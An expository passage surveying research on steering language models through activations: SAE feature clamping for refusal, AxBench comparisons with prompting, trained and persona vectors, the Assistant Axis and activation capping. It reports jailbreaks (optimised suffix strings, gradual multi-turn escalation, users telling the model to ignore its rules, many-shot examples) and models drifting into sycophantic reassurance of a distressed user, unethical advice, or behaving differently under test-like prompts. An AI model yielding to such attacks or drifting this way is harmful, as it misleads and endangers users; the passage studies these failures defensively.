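O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested the method as a safeguard on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already received extensive safety training. To find candidate features, they asked the model for instructions for making a petrol bomb and recorded the 52 features that were active in at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each one to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and selected feature 22373, which increased refusals of harmful prompts the most.

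The table compares this feature with a gentler one, feature 20528, and with a written instruction to behave responsibly. In the "only flagged prompts" row, the researchers clamped feature 22373 only when the text filter WildGuard classified the prompt as unsafe. The first two columns use prompts from the dataset released with WildGuard.

| Setting | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | XSTest harmless refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
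|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Written instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 34.4% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Feature 22373 at 12, only flagged prompts | 85.9% | 9.1% | 22.0% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

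Setting feature 22373 to 12 made the model refuse nearly all harmful prompts, but it also refused two-thirds of the harmless ones and lost more than half its accuracy on school mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so accuracy fell because the steered model answered wrongly. On MMLU it chose option C far too often, and its scores fell in every subject, including high-school world history, where accuracy dropped from 81% to 27%.

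The SAE's imperfect reconstruction isn't the main cause of the damage either. When the researchers passed activations through the SAE without changing any feature, MMLU fell by only 2.3 points and the mathematics score rose slightly. The damage isn't specific to refusal, since clamping a feature for Western philosophy lowered the benchmark scores too, in some cases by more. Clamping that feature also led the model to describe the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles as the creation of "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing".

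Lower strengths gave a better trade-off. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, clamping one feature to 1.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 72.8%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3.1% to 6.9%, and MMLU fell by 2.4 points. The useful clamping values were much lower than for Phi-3, so a developer has to find them separately for each model and SAE.

Mild steering also helped against a type of jailbreak in which a program searches for a string of text that suppresses refusals. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 to 4 cut the attack's success rate on Phi-3 from 53.8% to 13.0%, while the model's MMLU score fell by 3 points. However, the strings had been optimised against models without steering, and an attacker who optimised them against the steered model might succeed more often. In conversations where GPT-4o gradually led the model towards a harmful request, clamping feature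 22373 to 12 lowered the success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%. The written instruction lowered it to 29.4%, with almost no loss on the benchmarks.

Using WildGuard to decide when to steer removed most of the side effects. As with CAST, blocking every flagged prompt would be more reliable, but steering could refuse fewer of the harmless prompts that the filter flags by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering when the filter is uncertain about a prompt, though they did not test this.

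### Why a label may not predict the effect

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and describing what those texts have in common. The label therefore describes when the encoder turns the feature on. Clamping the feature changes how much of its decoder vector is in the activation, and the effect depends on what the later layers do with that vector. The autoencoder's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and has no term for the model's output.

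In O'Brien and colleagues' search, all 52 candidate features were active while the model refused, but only nine of them increased refusals of harmful prompts by more than one percentage point when clamped. Clamping the philosophy feature, one of the 52, reduced these refusals from 57.5% to 34%.

Features with similar descriptions can also behave differently. In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers described ten groups of three to five features that looked alike in a post on Transformer Circuits Thread. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when the researchers steered against it. For example, three features seemed related to blue, judging by the words they promoted, but only one changed the answer to a question about the colour of a sapphire.

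*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains part of the problem by distinguishing *input features*, which detect patterns in the text, from *output features*, which directly influence the next word. In two Gemma 2 models, input features were common in the early layers and output features in the late ones. Few features did both well. One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model responded strongly to the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". At a suitable strength, a layer-22 feature for hair produced fluent sentences about hair, although it did not respond mainly to words about hair.

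### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues propose testing each feature before using it. They first list the 20 tokens that the feature's vector most favours, by comparing the vector with the stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Then they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and check whether any of those tokens has become likely:

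P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P with the feature turned up − P without it

Here p is the probability of the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions, r is its rank, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the token ranks 3rd in a vocabulary of 256,000 and has a probability of 0.2, P is almost exactly 0.2. The score is therefore roughly the increase in that token's probability. The hair feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. The test needs only one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples.

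Filtering out features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of all features. Steering with features that scored at least 0.9 produced an average of 1.1 to 1.4 listed tokens per short text, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for all features. This test favours the method because it uses the same list of tokens as the output score. The gain was smaller but still clear on AxBench, a benchmark where a language model grades the steered text. Filtering raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another, compared with about 1.07 for prompting.

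Part of that gain may come from dropping difficult concepts. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. A filter that rejects the only feature for a behaviour doesn't help a developer who needs to control that behaviour. Arad and colleagues also tested only single features in one family of models.

Controlling a behaviour may require many features, since SAEs often split a broad concept into several narrower ones. Existing methods rank features by how differently they respond to wanted and unwanted text, then steer with the top hundred or more. Liu and colleagues tested whether this ranking finds the features with the most effect. They kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. They repeated this 32 times, and some of the mixtures steered better than the original top 100.

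They therefore add features whose vectors are similar to those of the top-ranked ones, at reduced strength. This improved the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method they tried, but typically by only about one percentage point. The largest gain was on reducing toxic text with Llama 2, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3%, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary difference-in-means vector. On Gemma 2, however, the ordinary vector was slightly better than every SAE method at making the model use information in its prompt that conflicted with what it had learned. The SAE methods also need examples of wanted and unwanted text, so they lose the advantage of working without labels.

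### Single neurons as an alternative

Researchers began training SAEs because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which made them seem too hard to interpret. A neuron is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network. It computes a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. A neuron is therefore much like a steering vector that the model itself switches on and off, and it requires no extra training.

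In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons in open-weight models as tools for safety work, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on both the text that activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models and to examine models trained to forget hazardous knowledge.

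Looking at a neuron's output also helps with the labelling problem. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time. The interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar view the same month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons were sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

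If the steering result holds more widely, developers may not need to train an SAE just to steer a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 2 billion tokens, which took around a week on one Nvidia A100 chip. That is practical for a small model, but the computation grows with the size of the model and the number of features, and every new model needs a new SAE. Using the features takes far less computation. The clamping formula contains only one feature's number and vector, so a developer who edits a single feature doesn't need to run the decoder.

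Using neurons avoids the need to train an SAE, but a developer still has to find suitable neurons, set their strength and check for side effects like those in the bias and refusal studies. For detection, labelling a few examples and training a classifier may be more worthwhile than either method, since trained classifiers usually outperformed neurons. SAEs may remain useful for examining what a model is doing. In June 2026, researchers in the same fellowship programme reported on Transformer Circuits Thread that they had trained SAEs on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. The resulting features captured more of a transcript's general character and left far fewer activations for a person to read.

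## AxBench: steering tested against prompting and fine-tuning

Before training an SAE or searching for useful neurons, a developer can write the model an instruction, which takes minutes and which anyone can read and revise. A study that compares a steered model only with the same model without steering can show that the vector has an effect, but not that it justifies the extra work. O'Brien and colleagues' tests on Phi-3 gave reason to doubt that it does, since a written instruction sometimes protected the model better than clamping a feature.

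*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning, steering vectors and SAE features on a large scale, using the same concepts and the same scoring for all of them.

### Concepts, tasks and scores

AxBench covers the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's instruction-following Gemma 2 model, at two layers each. Each of the four combinations of model and layer has 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees". They are automatically written labels for SAE features at that layer. Each concept comes with 72 training replies that contain it and 72 that don't.

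The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method must distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. In steering, it must make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. For the prompting baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. Every method gets ten new instructions per concept, and the researchers use five to choose the steering strength and the other five to compute the score.

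GPT-4o-mini also acts as the judge. It gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is a harmonic mean, so it is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. The table compares the harmonic mean with an ordinary average for an example in which a user asks for a soup recipe and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge.

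| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe that works the bridge in naturally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recipe with a forced mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Normal recipe, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Fluent essay on the bridge, no recipe | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "Bridge" repeated until the reply ends | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

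The essay ignores the user's request for soup, yet it would still get two-thirds of full marks under an ordinary average. Under the harmonic mean, a method gains nothing from steering so strong that it ruins the answer or so weak that the concept never appears.

A reply that earns at least one point on each of the three tests scores between 1 and 2, and any other reply scores 0. An average of 0.2 therefore means that between 10% and 20% of replies were at least passable on all three tests.

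### The ranking for steering

The table gives the steering scores for the concepts from layer 20 of each model.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Activations of the prompt, along several trained directions | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | Small trained additions to the weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
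| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along one averaged direction | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | Activations, along one feature's vector | 0.151 | 0.191 |

On the 9B model, at least 54% of replies passed all three tests with prompting, compared with at most 19% with SAE features. The concepts were the SAE features' own labels, yet this may have lowered their scores. If a label is wrong, the feature is tested on a concept it never represented, while the trained methods learn that concept from examples.

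Prompting clearly led only on the larger model. On the 2B model, LoReFT and full fine-tuning nearly matched it, and at layer 10 LoReFT was slightly ahead (0.701 against 0.698). A larger model usually follows instructions better, which would help prompting more than the other methods. AxBench counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits activations without changing the model's weights, so at least one form of internal control could compete with prompting in the original AxBench results.

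Steering and fine-tuning are closely related. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that small changes to weights and to activations are equivalent to a first approximation, and they derive conditions under which steering can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning.

### The ranking for detection

The methods ranked differently on detection. Difference-in-means vectors, linear probes and ReFT-r1 all had an average AUROC of about 0.94, slightly above a prompted language model at 0.93. SAE features again did poorly, at about 0.70. The task was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached about 0.91.

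A difference-in-means vector was therefore among the best detectors but a poor way to steer. Better detection did not improve steering with SAE features either. When Wu, Arora and colleagues ignored the features' labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, the detection score rose to about 0.92, close to the other methods. The steering score fell slightly, from 0.151 to 0.132 on the 2B model and from 0.191 to 0.186 on the 9B model.

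### ReFT-r1: one vector for both tasks

Wu, Arora and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 to do both jobs with a single vector w. For detection, it scores each token's activation:

aᵢ = ReLU(w·hᵢ)

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the method averages the k highest token scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to every activation:

hᵢ' = hᵢ + m·w, where m is the mean of the k largest scores

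loss = −log p(reply containing the concept) + λ × (sum of the other scores)

Suppose five tokens score 0, 0.2, 4, 2 and 0.1, and k is 2. Then m is 3, so the method adds 3w to each token's activation. The second term of the loss is 0.3λ, and minimising it pushes the three lowest scores towards zero. The first term makes w useful for steering because it trains w to make the wanted reply more likely. The second keeps w useful for detection because it discourages high scores on tokens that have little to do with the concept. After training, the developer steers by adding a fixed multiple of w, as with a difference-in-means vector.

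ReFT-r1 roughly doubled the difference-in-means score on the 9B model and nearly tripled it on the 2B model, but it remained well behind prompting.

### A partial defence of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame part of the SAE result on the labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by subject, and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag. They discarded rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches per site and chose a steering strength for each.

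With these features, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B improved greatly and came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several sites. But LoRA's 0.602 was one of the weaker fine-tuning results, and prompting still scored higher. Prompting's score also rose, probably because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than the automatic labels. The selection of concepts limits what a developer can conclude, since the result covers only those with a well-matched SAE feature, while AxBench drew its concepts at random.

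Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some replies that were about the right concept or a closely related one. A small trial with students gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another. Jørgensen and Hansen still recommend SAE steering for research rather than for products, because they see it as a controlled form of damage to the model.

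### Training vectors on preferences

Several of the researchers behind AxBench tried to improve the vectors themselves. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, note that developers train chat models by showing them better and worse replies, while ReFT-r1 learns only from examples of the wanted reply. Their objective, RePS, uses pairs. For the same instruction x, one reply y⁺ contains the concept and the other, y⁻, doesn't. With the vector added, training increases

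Δ = β × (average log-probability per token of y⁺) − (average log-probability per token of y⁻)

loss = −log sigmoid(Δ)

The weight β is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model assigns y⁺ a much lower probability than y⁻. Suppose β is 1 and the averages are −1.5 for y⁺ and −1.0 for y⁻. Then Δ is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. If training changes the averages to −0.8 and −2.0, Δ rises to 1.2 and the loss falls to 0.26.

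A second term does the reverse by removing the vector's direction from the activations wherever they point along it, and rewarding the model for then preferring y⁻. The same vector can therefore be trained both to introduce a concept and to suppress it.

The vector narrowed the gap to prompting but still scored lower in most settings. At layer 10 of the 2B model, it beat prompting by 0.756 to 0.698. At layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models, and on the newer 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models, it scored 17–18% lower than prompting (1.269 against 1.547 on the 27B model, for example). At layer 31 of the 9B model, it scored 42% lower, so the choice of layer can matter more than the training objective.

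Much of the progress came without training on preferences. Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained vectors only on examples of the wanted reply, with the same careful search for good settings and with randomly varied steering strengths during training. At layer 20 of the 9B model, these vectors scored 0.788, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1. The preference objective added another 0.104 there, but only 0.011 on Gemma 3 12B.

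### HyperSteer: generating a vector from an instruction

All of these methods need examples and training for every new concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network on about 16,000 steering instructions to produce the vectors. The network takes a written instruction, such as one asking for C++ syntax, along with the main model's activations on the user's prompt, and returns a vector for that pair.

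On concepts from its training data, HyperSteer slightly outscored prompting, by 0.742 to 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.091 to 1.075 on the 9B model. On new concepts, prompting outscored HyperSteer, by 0.762 to 0.608 on the 2B model and 1.091 to 0.934 on the 9B model. The test on new concepts is the fairer comparison because prompting needs no training for any concept.

Much of the gain came from fitting the vector to the user's prompt. A version that received only the steering instruction, and so produced the same vector for every prompt, scored 0.751 on familiar concepts with the 9B model. The full version is also much larger than a typical steering method, because its second network is a trained copy of the main model with some later layers removed.

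### Copying what a prompt does to the activations

An instruction changes a model's output by changing its activations, so a steering vector could in principle imitate it. To measure this change, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write a reply under an instruction, then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction and took the difference between the two sets of activations at every token.

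The differences were very uneven. With an instruction to flatter the user, the activations changed strongly at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering, and hardly at all elsewhere. A normal steering vector, by contrast, pushes equally hard on every token. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

h' = h + α·ReLU(w·h + b)·z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b are a small probe that sets how much of it each token gets. Suppose w·h + b is 2 at the end of a sentence and −1 in the middle of a word. With α = 1, the first token gets 2z and the second gets nothing. Training adjusts z, w and b at every layer until the activations match those the instruction produced.

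This version scored higher than prompting on both AxBench models (0.871 against 0.731, and 1.120 against 1.075). On the 2B model, its answers included the concept more often but were noticeably less relevant to the user's request. It also brought out personality traits better than prompting in three other models, by about one point out of 100 on two Llama models and 12 points on Qwen 2.5.

On IFEval, a test of formatting rules and reply languages, Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of instructions with prompting and 71.9% with the best steering method. On three smaller models, the best steering method ranged from 3.5 points behind prompting to 7.4 points ahead. Some rules include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "several sections" can't specify that number. When these rules were excluded, steering at every layer beat prompting on three of the four models. Combining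 prompting and steering worked best, and on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction plus steering at one layer raised the share of instructions followed to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

### Is the problem the vector or the way it is added?

The early steering vectors may have been weak because of the *form* of the method, which adds one fixed vector to every token, or because of the *estimator*, the procedure that finds the vector. Hewitt takes up this distinction in *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. He cites the paper for the finding that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences in means and harm text quality less.

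The AxBench scores for layer 20 support this, because five of the methods work in the same way, by adding one fixed vector at one layer.

| Form | How the researchers found the vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, one layer | Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fixed vector, one layer | ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Fixed vector, one layer | Wanted replies only, better settings | 0.568 | 0.788 |
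| Fixed vector, one layer | Preferences | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Fixed vector, one layer | Copying a prompt's effect | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| New vector for each prompt | HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Fixed vector, every layer | Copying a prompt's effect | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Variable strength, every layer | Copying a prompt's effect | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | | 0.731 | 1.075 |

On the 9B model, a better way of estimating the steering vector nearly triples the score without changing the form of the intervention. But no single fixed vector scores as high as prompting, and the methods that match or beat prompting on either model have more freedom than a single fixed vector. Steering at every layer seems to help more than varying the strength by token. On the 9B model, steering at every layer instead of one adds 0.150 for a fixed vector, and varying the strength then adds another 0.067.

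A case from November 2026 points to both factors. A widely read blog post described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved a small Qwen model at mathematics by writing a program that edited the Qwen model's weights. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that the edit amounts to steering against repetition along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. The form of the intervention mattered, since training the rule that sets the strength raised performance further. The estimator mattered too, since the direction Astra built from short synthetic examples worked substantially better than one built from Qwen's own output.

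Trained vectors are harder to interpret than you might expect from their scores. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. So a developer who tests a trained vector at one strength can't assume that a higher strength will produce more of the same behaviour.

### When the user tries to override the rule

The task in AxBench is to mention a given concept, mostly a harmless subject. A safeguard usually has to keep something out of a reply, often against the user's wishes. Wu, Yu and colleagues came closer to this by using their vectors to suppress concepts and comparing this with instructing the model to avoid them. They reversed the concept score, so a reply without the concept gets 2 points.

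In the first test, the user's request led towards one of 100 AxBench concepts. The second test used 20 rules that a program can check, such as whether a reply includes a telephone number, and the user also told the model to ignore its instructions.

| Test | Method | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request leads towards the concept | Instruction | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Request leads towards the concept | Preference-trained vector | 1.035 | 1.031 |
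| User tries to override the rule | Instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| User tries to override the rule | Instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| User tries to override the rule | Preference-trained vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The instruction did better in the first test, but the vector did much better in the second. The researchers report that vectors were also harder to override on the two Gemma 2 models. A written rule is part of the model's input, so the user's text can counteract it, whereas the software adds the vector whatever the user writes. The larger model, which follows instructions better, was also easier to prompt into ignoring the rule.

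The vector's advantage was smaller against another attack, which fills the prompt with many examples of the model breaking the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector did much better than an instruction placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. However, the model tends to reveal an instruction placed last.

Both attacks target written instructions. An attacker who knew about the vector could look for requests that counteract it, but the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't compare steering with an output filter, the most obvious alternative. They scored the 20 rules with small programs, and an operator could run the same programs as a filter to catch every violation. Steering would be more useful for rules that no simple program can check, and a fair test on those rules would compare it with a trained text filter.

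### Safety, long conversations and larger models

AxBench doesn't measure whether a method stops dangerous answers or how many responses to harmless requests it makes worse. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tests methods on misalignment and misuse, comparing system instructions and a refusal vector with small trained additions to the model. It trains each addition twice, once on text about the wanted principles and once on control text, and uses the difference between the two results so that training effects unrelated to the principles cancel out.

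Each conversation in the benchmark has one instruction and one reply. In Wu, Yu and colleagues' tests, the replies stopped at 128 tokens for Gemma 2 and 768 for Gemma 3. A vector that slightly distorts every token might do more damage over a long session, and a model might gradually lose track of an instruction given at the start, but AxBench can't show which problem is worse.

All the models in these AxBench comparisons come from the Gemma family, and the largest has 27 billion weights. Frontier models follow instructions far more reliably, so prompting would probably be harder to beat on ordinary requests. The results on overriding favor steering, but they come from four Gemma models and may not apply to models trained to resist such attempts.

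### How much computation does steering save?

Researchers often recommend steering vectors because they take little memory and computation to run. In *On representation steering*, Wu complains that researchers mostly assert this without working out the figures, and estimates them for a typical model with 7 billion weights. The table compares the extra memory and the extra computation per generated token in a conversation of 4,096 tokens.

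| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction of 100 tokens | about 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Steering vector | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| LoRA at one layer | 0.39% | 0.003% |

The steering vector adds about 300 times less computation than the instruction, but the instruction adds so little that the saving hardly matters. The instruction's share shrinks further as the conversation gets longer. These figures are calculated, not measured, and some of the post's figures for computation disagree with each other, though all are below 2%.

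To get that small saving, an operator has to store the vectors and adapt the software that runs the model. The methods that matched prompting on AxBench also need more computation than a single vector. HyperSteer runs its second network for every new prompt, and the prompt-copying method computes a dot product for every token at every layer.

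## Steering persona and honesty

The text filters in the earlier comparisons screen for recognisable content, such as advice on weapons or hacking. But a model can also do harm by flattering a user, lying about its own mistakes or slowly ceasing to behave like an assistant, and each message may look acceptable by itself. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test conversation in which the user came to believe they were developing a new theory of machine consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. The model, Qwen 3 32B, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," which contains nothing that a filter for dangerous subjects is trained to detect.

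### From a trait description to a vector

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search for directions that stand for character traits. A developer supplies only a trait's name and description, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The pipeline then takes four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, questions that give the trait a chance to appear, and a scoring guide.
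2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A language model acting as judge scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100.
4. The software averages the activations over each answer's tokens and computes the difference in means between the two groups of answers.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) followed this recipe on a small Llama model with five pairs of instructions and 400 answers. To filter out answers that did not match their instruction, it kept those meant to show the trait only if they scored above 50 and the others only if they scored below 50. The recipe improves on earlier steering vectors because researchers don't have to collect examples by hand.

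The pipeline depends on the model acting out the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested it on 53 traits in two open models. In Qwen3-8B, steering could strengthen 28 traits, 24 were already strong without it, and one barely responded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was harder to change, with 18 steerable traits, and it refused to write any "evil" examples. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the same model did work for that trait. Combining vectors was less predictable, and steering towards two traits at once sometimes weakened both.

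A developer can monitor a model without affecting its capability by taking the dot product of a persona vector and the model's activations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this at every saved stage of fine-tuning. It runs the model on 115 neutral prompts, averages the activations and tracks how far the average has moved along each trait's direction. It uses activations instead of written answers because a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

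### Suppressing a trait at run time or during training

The direct way to suppress a trait is to subtract its vector while the model writes. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) on three open models, using vectors for sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented information as fact). The trait scores started between 4% and 34% and fell below 6% in every case. The text stayed coherent except when they steered Llama 3.1 against hallucination, which lowered the coherence score to 40% at the highest strength.

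In *preventative steering*, the developer instead adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it before release. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a projection of 5 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the missing 4. If the added vector supplies the 4 during training, the weights don't have to change to provide it, and the projection returns to 1 when the developer removes the vector.

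Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared run-time and preventative steering while teaching Qwen 2.5 7B a thousand facts about events after its training ended. Learning unfamiliar facts tends to make a model hallucinate more. Both methods brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100, but preventative steering preserved more of the new knowledge. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. Accuracy was 79% with preventative steering, which maintained MMLU scores, and 37% with run-time steering, which lowered them substantially.

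Tang and colleagues then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, which MMLU does not test. They fine-tuned models on data that strongly encouraged each trait, with and without preventative steering, and ran them on HarmBench, a standard collection of attacks. The table gives the results for hallucination at the highest steering strength.

| Model | Hallucination score after steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
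|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome here, but much of it may have only undone earlier damage, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. On the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%, while another safety score improved. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as steering strength increased, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single training run.

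Tang and colleagues also suppressed the traits much less than Chen and Arditi did. They steered one layer instead of all of them, and they used data chosen to bring out the trait. Either difference could explain the weaker suppression.

A developer can attempt the same thing in words through *inoculation prompting*, which adds to the training examples an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is used. Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* that preventative steering left a small Gemma model less sycophantic about mathematics than inoculation did, without making it less accurate. Sycophancy was also more likely to return in the inoculated model when the researchers put the instruction back. However, steering with a vector built from more general prompts did worse than inoculation.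 Both methods removed all signs of broader misalignment in two other tests, but those signs appeared in only 1.4% and 2.6% of answers to begin with. A reader pointed out that the tests used just eight questions, too few to support claims about such small effects.

### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

A persona vector represents one trait. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates a chat model's usual role, which they call the Assistant, from every other character it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editors to ghosts, and answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. After a judge removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role, they averaged the activations for each remaining role.

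When they applied principal component analysis to these averages, the main direction of variation was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lay near one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants near the other. The Assistant's own average lay almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* more simply:

v = (mean activation as the Assistant) − (mean activation over all fully played roles)

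Much of the axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. When the researchers used the axis to steer two models that had no chat training, the models described themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, and less often in spiritual terms.

### What pushes a conversation along the axis

To see how a model's position changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users for up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the Assistant's end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them steadily away. The effect was strongest when the user disclosed emotional distress, demanded that the model describe its inner experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

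The model's position depended mostly on the latest message, although "drift" suggests a slow build-up. The latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous one. A practical question could therefore bring a model back. In one conversation, Qwen played a criminal and gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it refused the next harmful question about half the time.

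Harmful answers were more likely the further a model was from the Assistant persona, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. This distance is an incomplete warning sign, because a model playing an angel is about as far from the Assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

Coding may be less safe from drift than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some of the 23 models it tested in long coding sessions with software tools. Adding a single text "anchor" to the conversation, which requires no access to activations, largely restored the assistant's usual manner. But on one test of formatting rules, the anchor did no better than a placebo with the same structure.

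### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' own remedy is *activation capping*, which sets a lower limit τ on an activation's projection onto the axis:

h' = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length one. If the projection h·v is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. Otherwise the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Capping is therefore a kind of conditional steering that uses the same direction to decide whether to steer and to make the correction.

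For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and τ = 2. The activation (3, 1, 4) has a projection of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, which is in the normal range, so capping leaves it unchanged. The activation (1, −1, 4) has a projection of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is 2.2 below τ. Capping adds 2.2v and gives (2.32, 0.76, 4), whose projection is 2. The third number stays the same because v's third component is 0.

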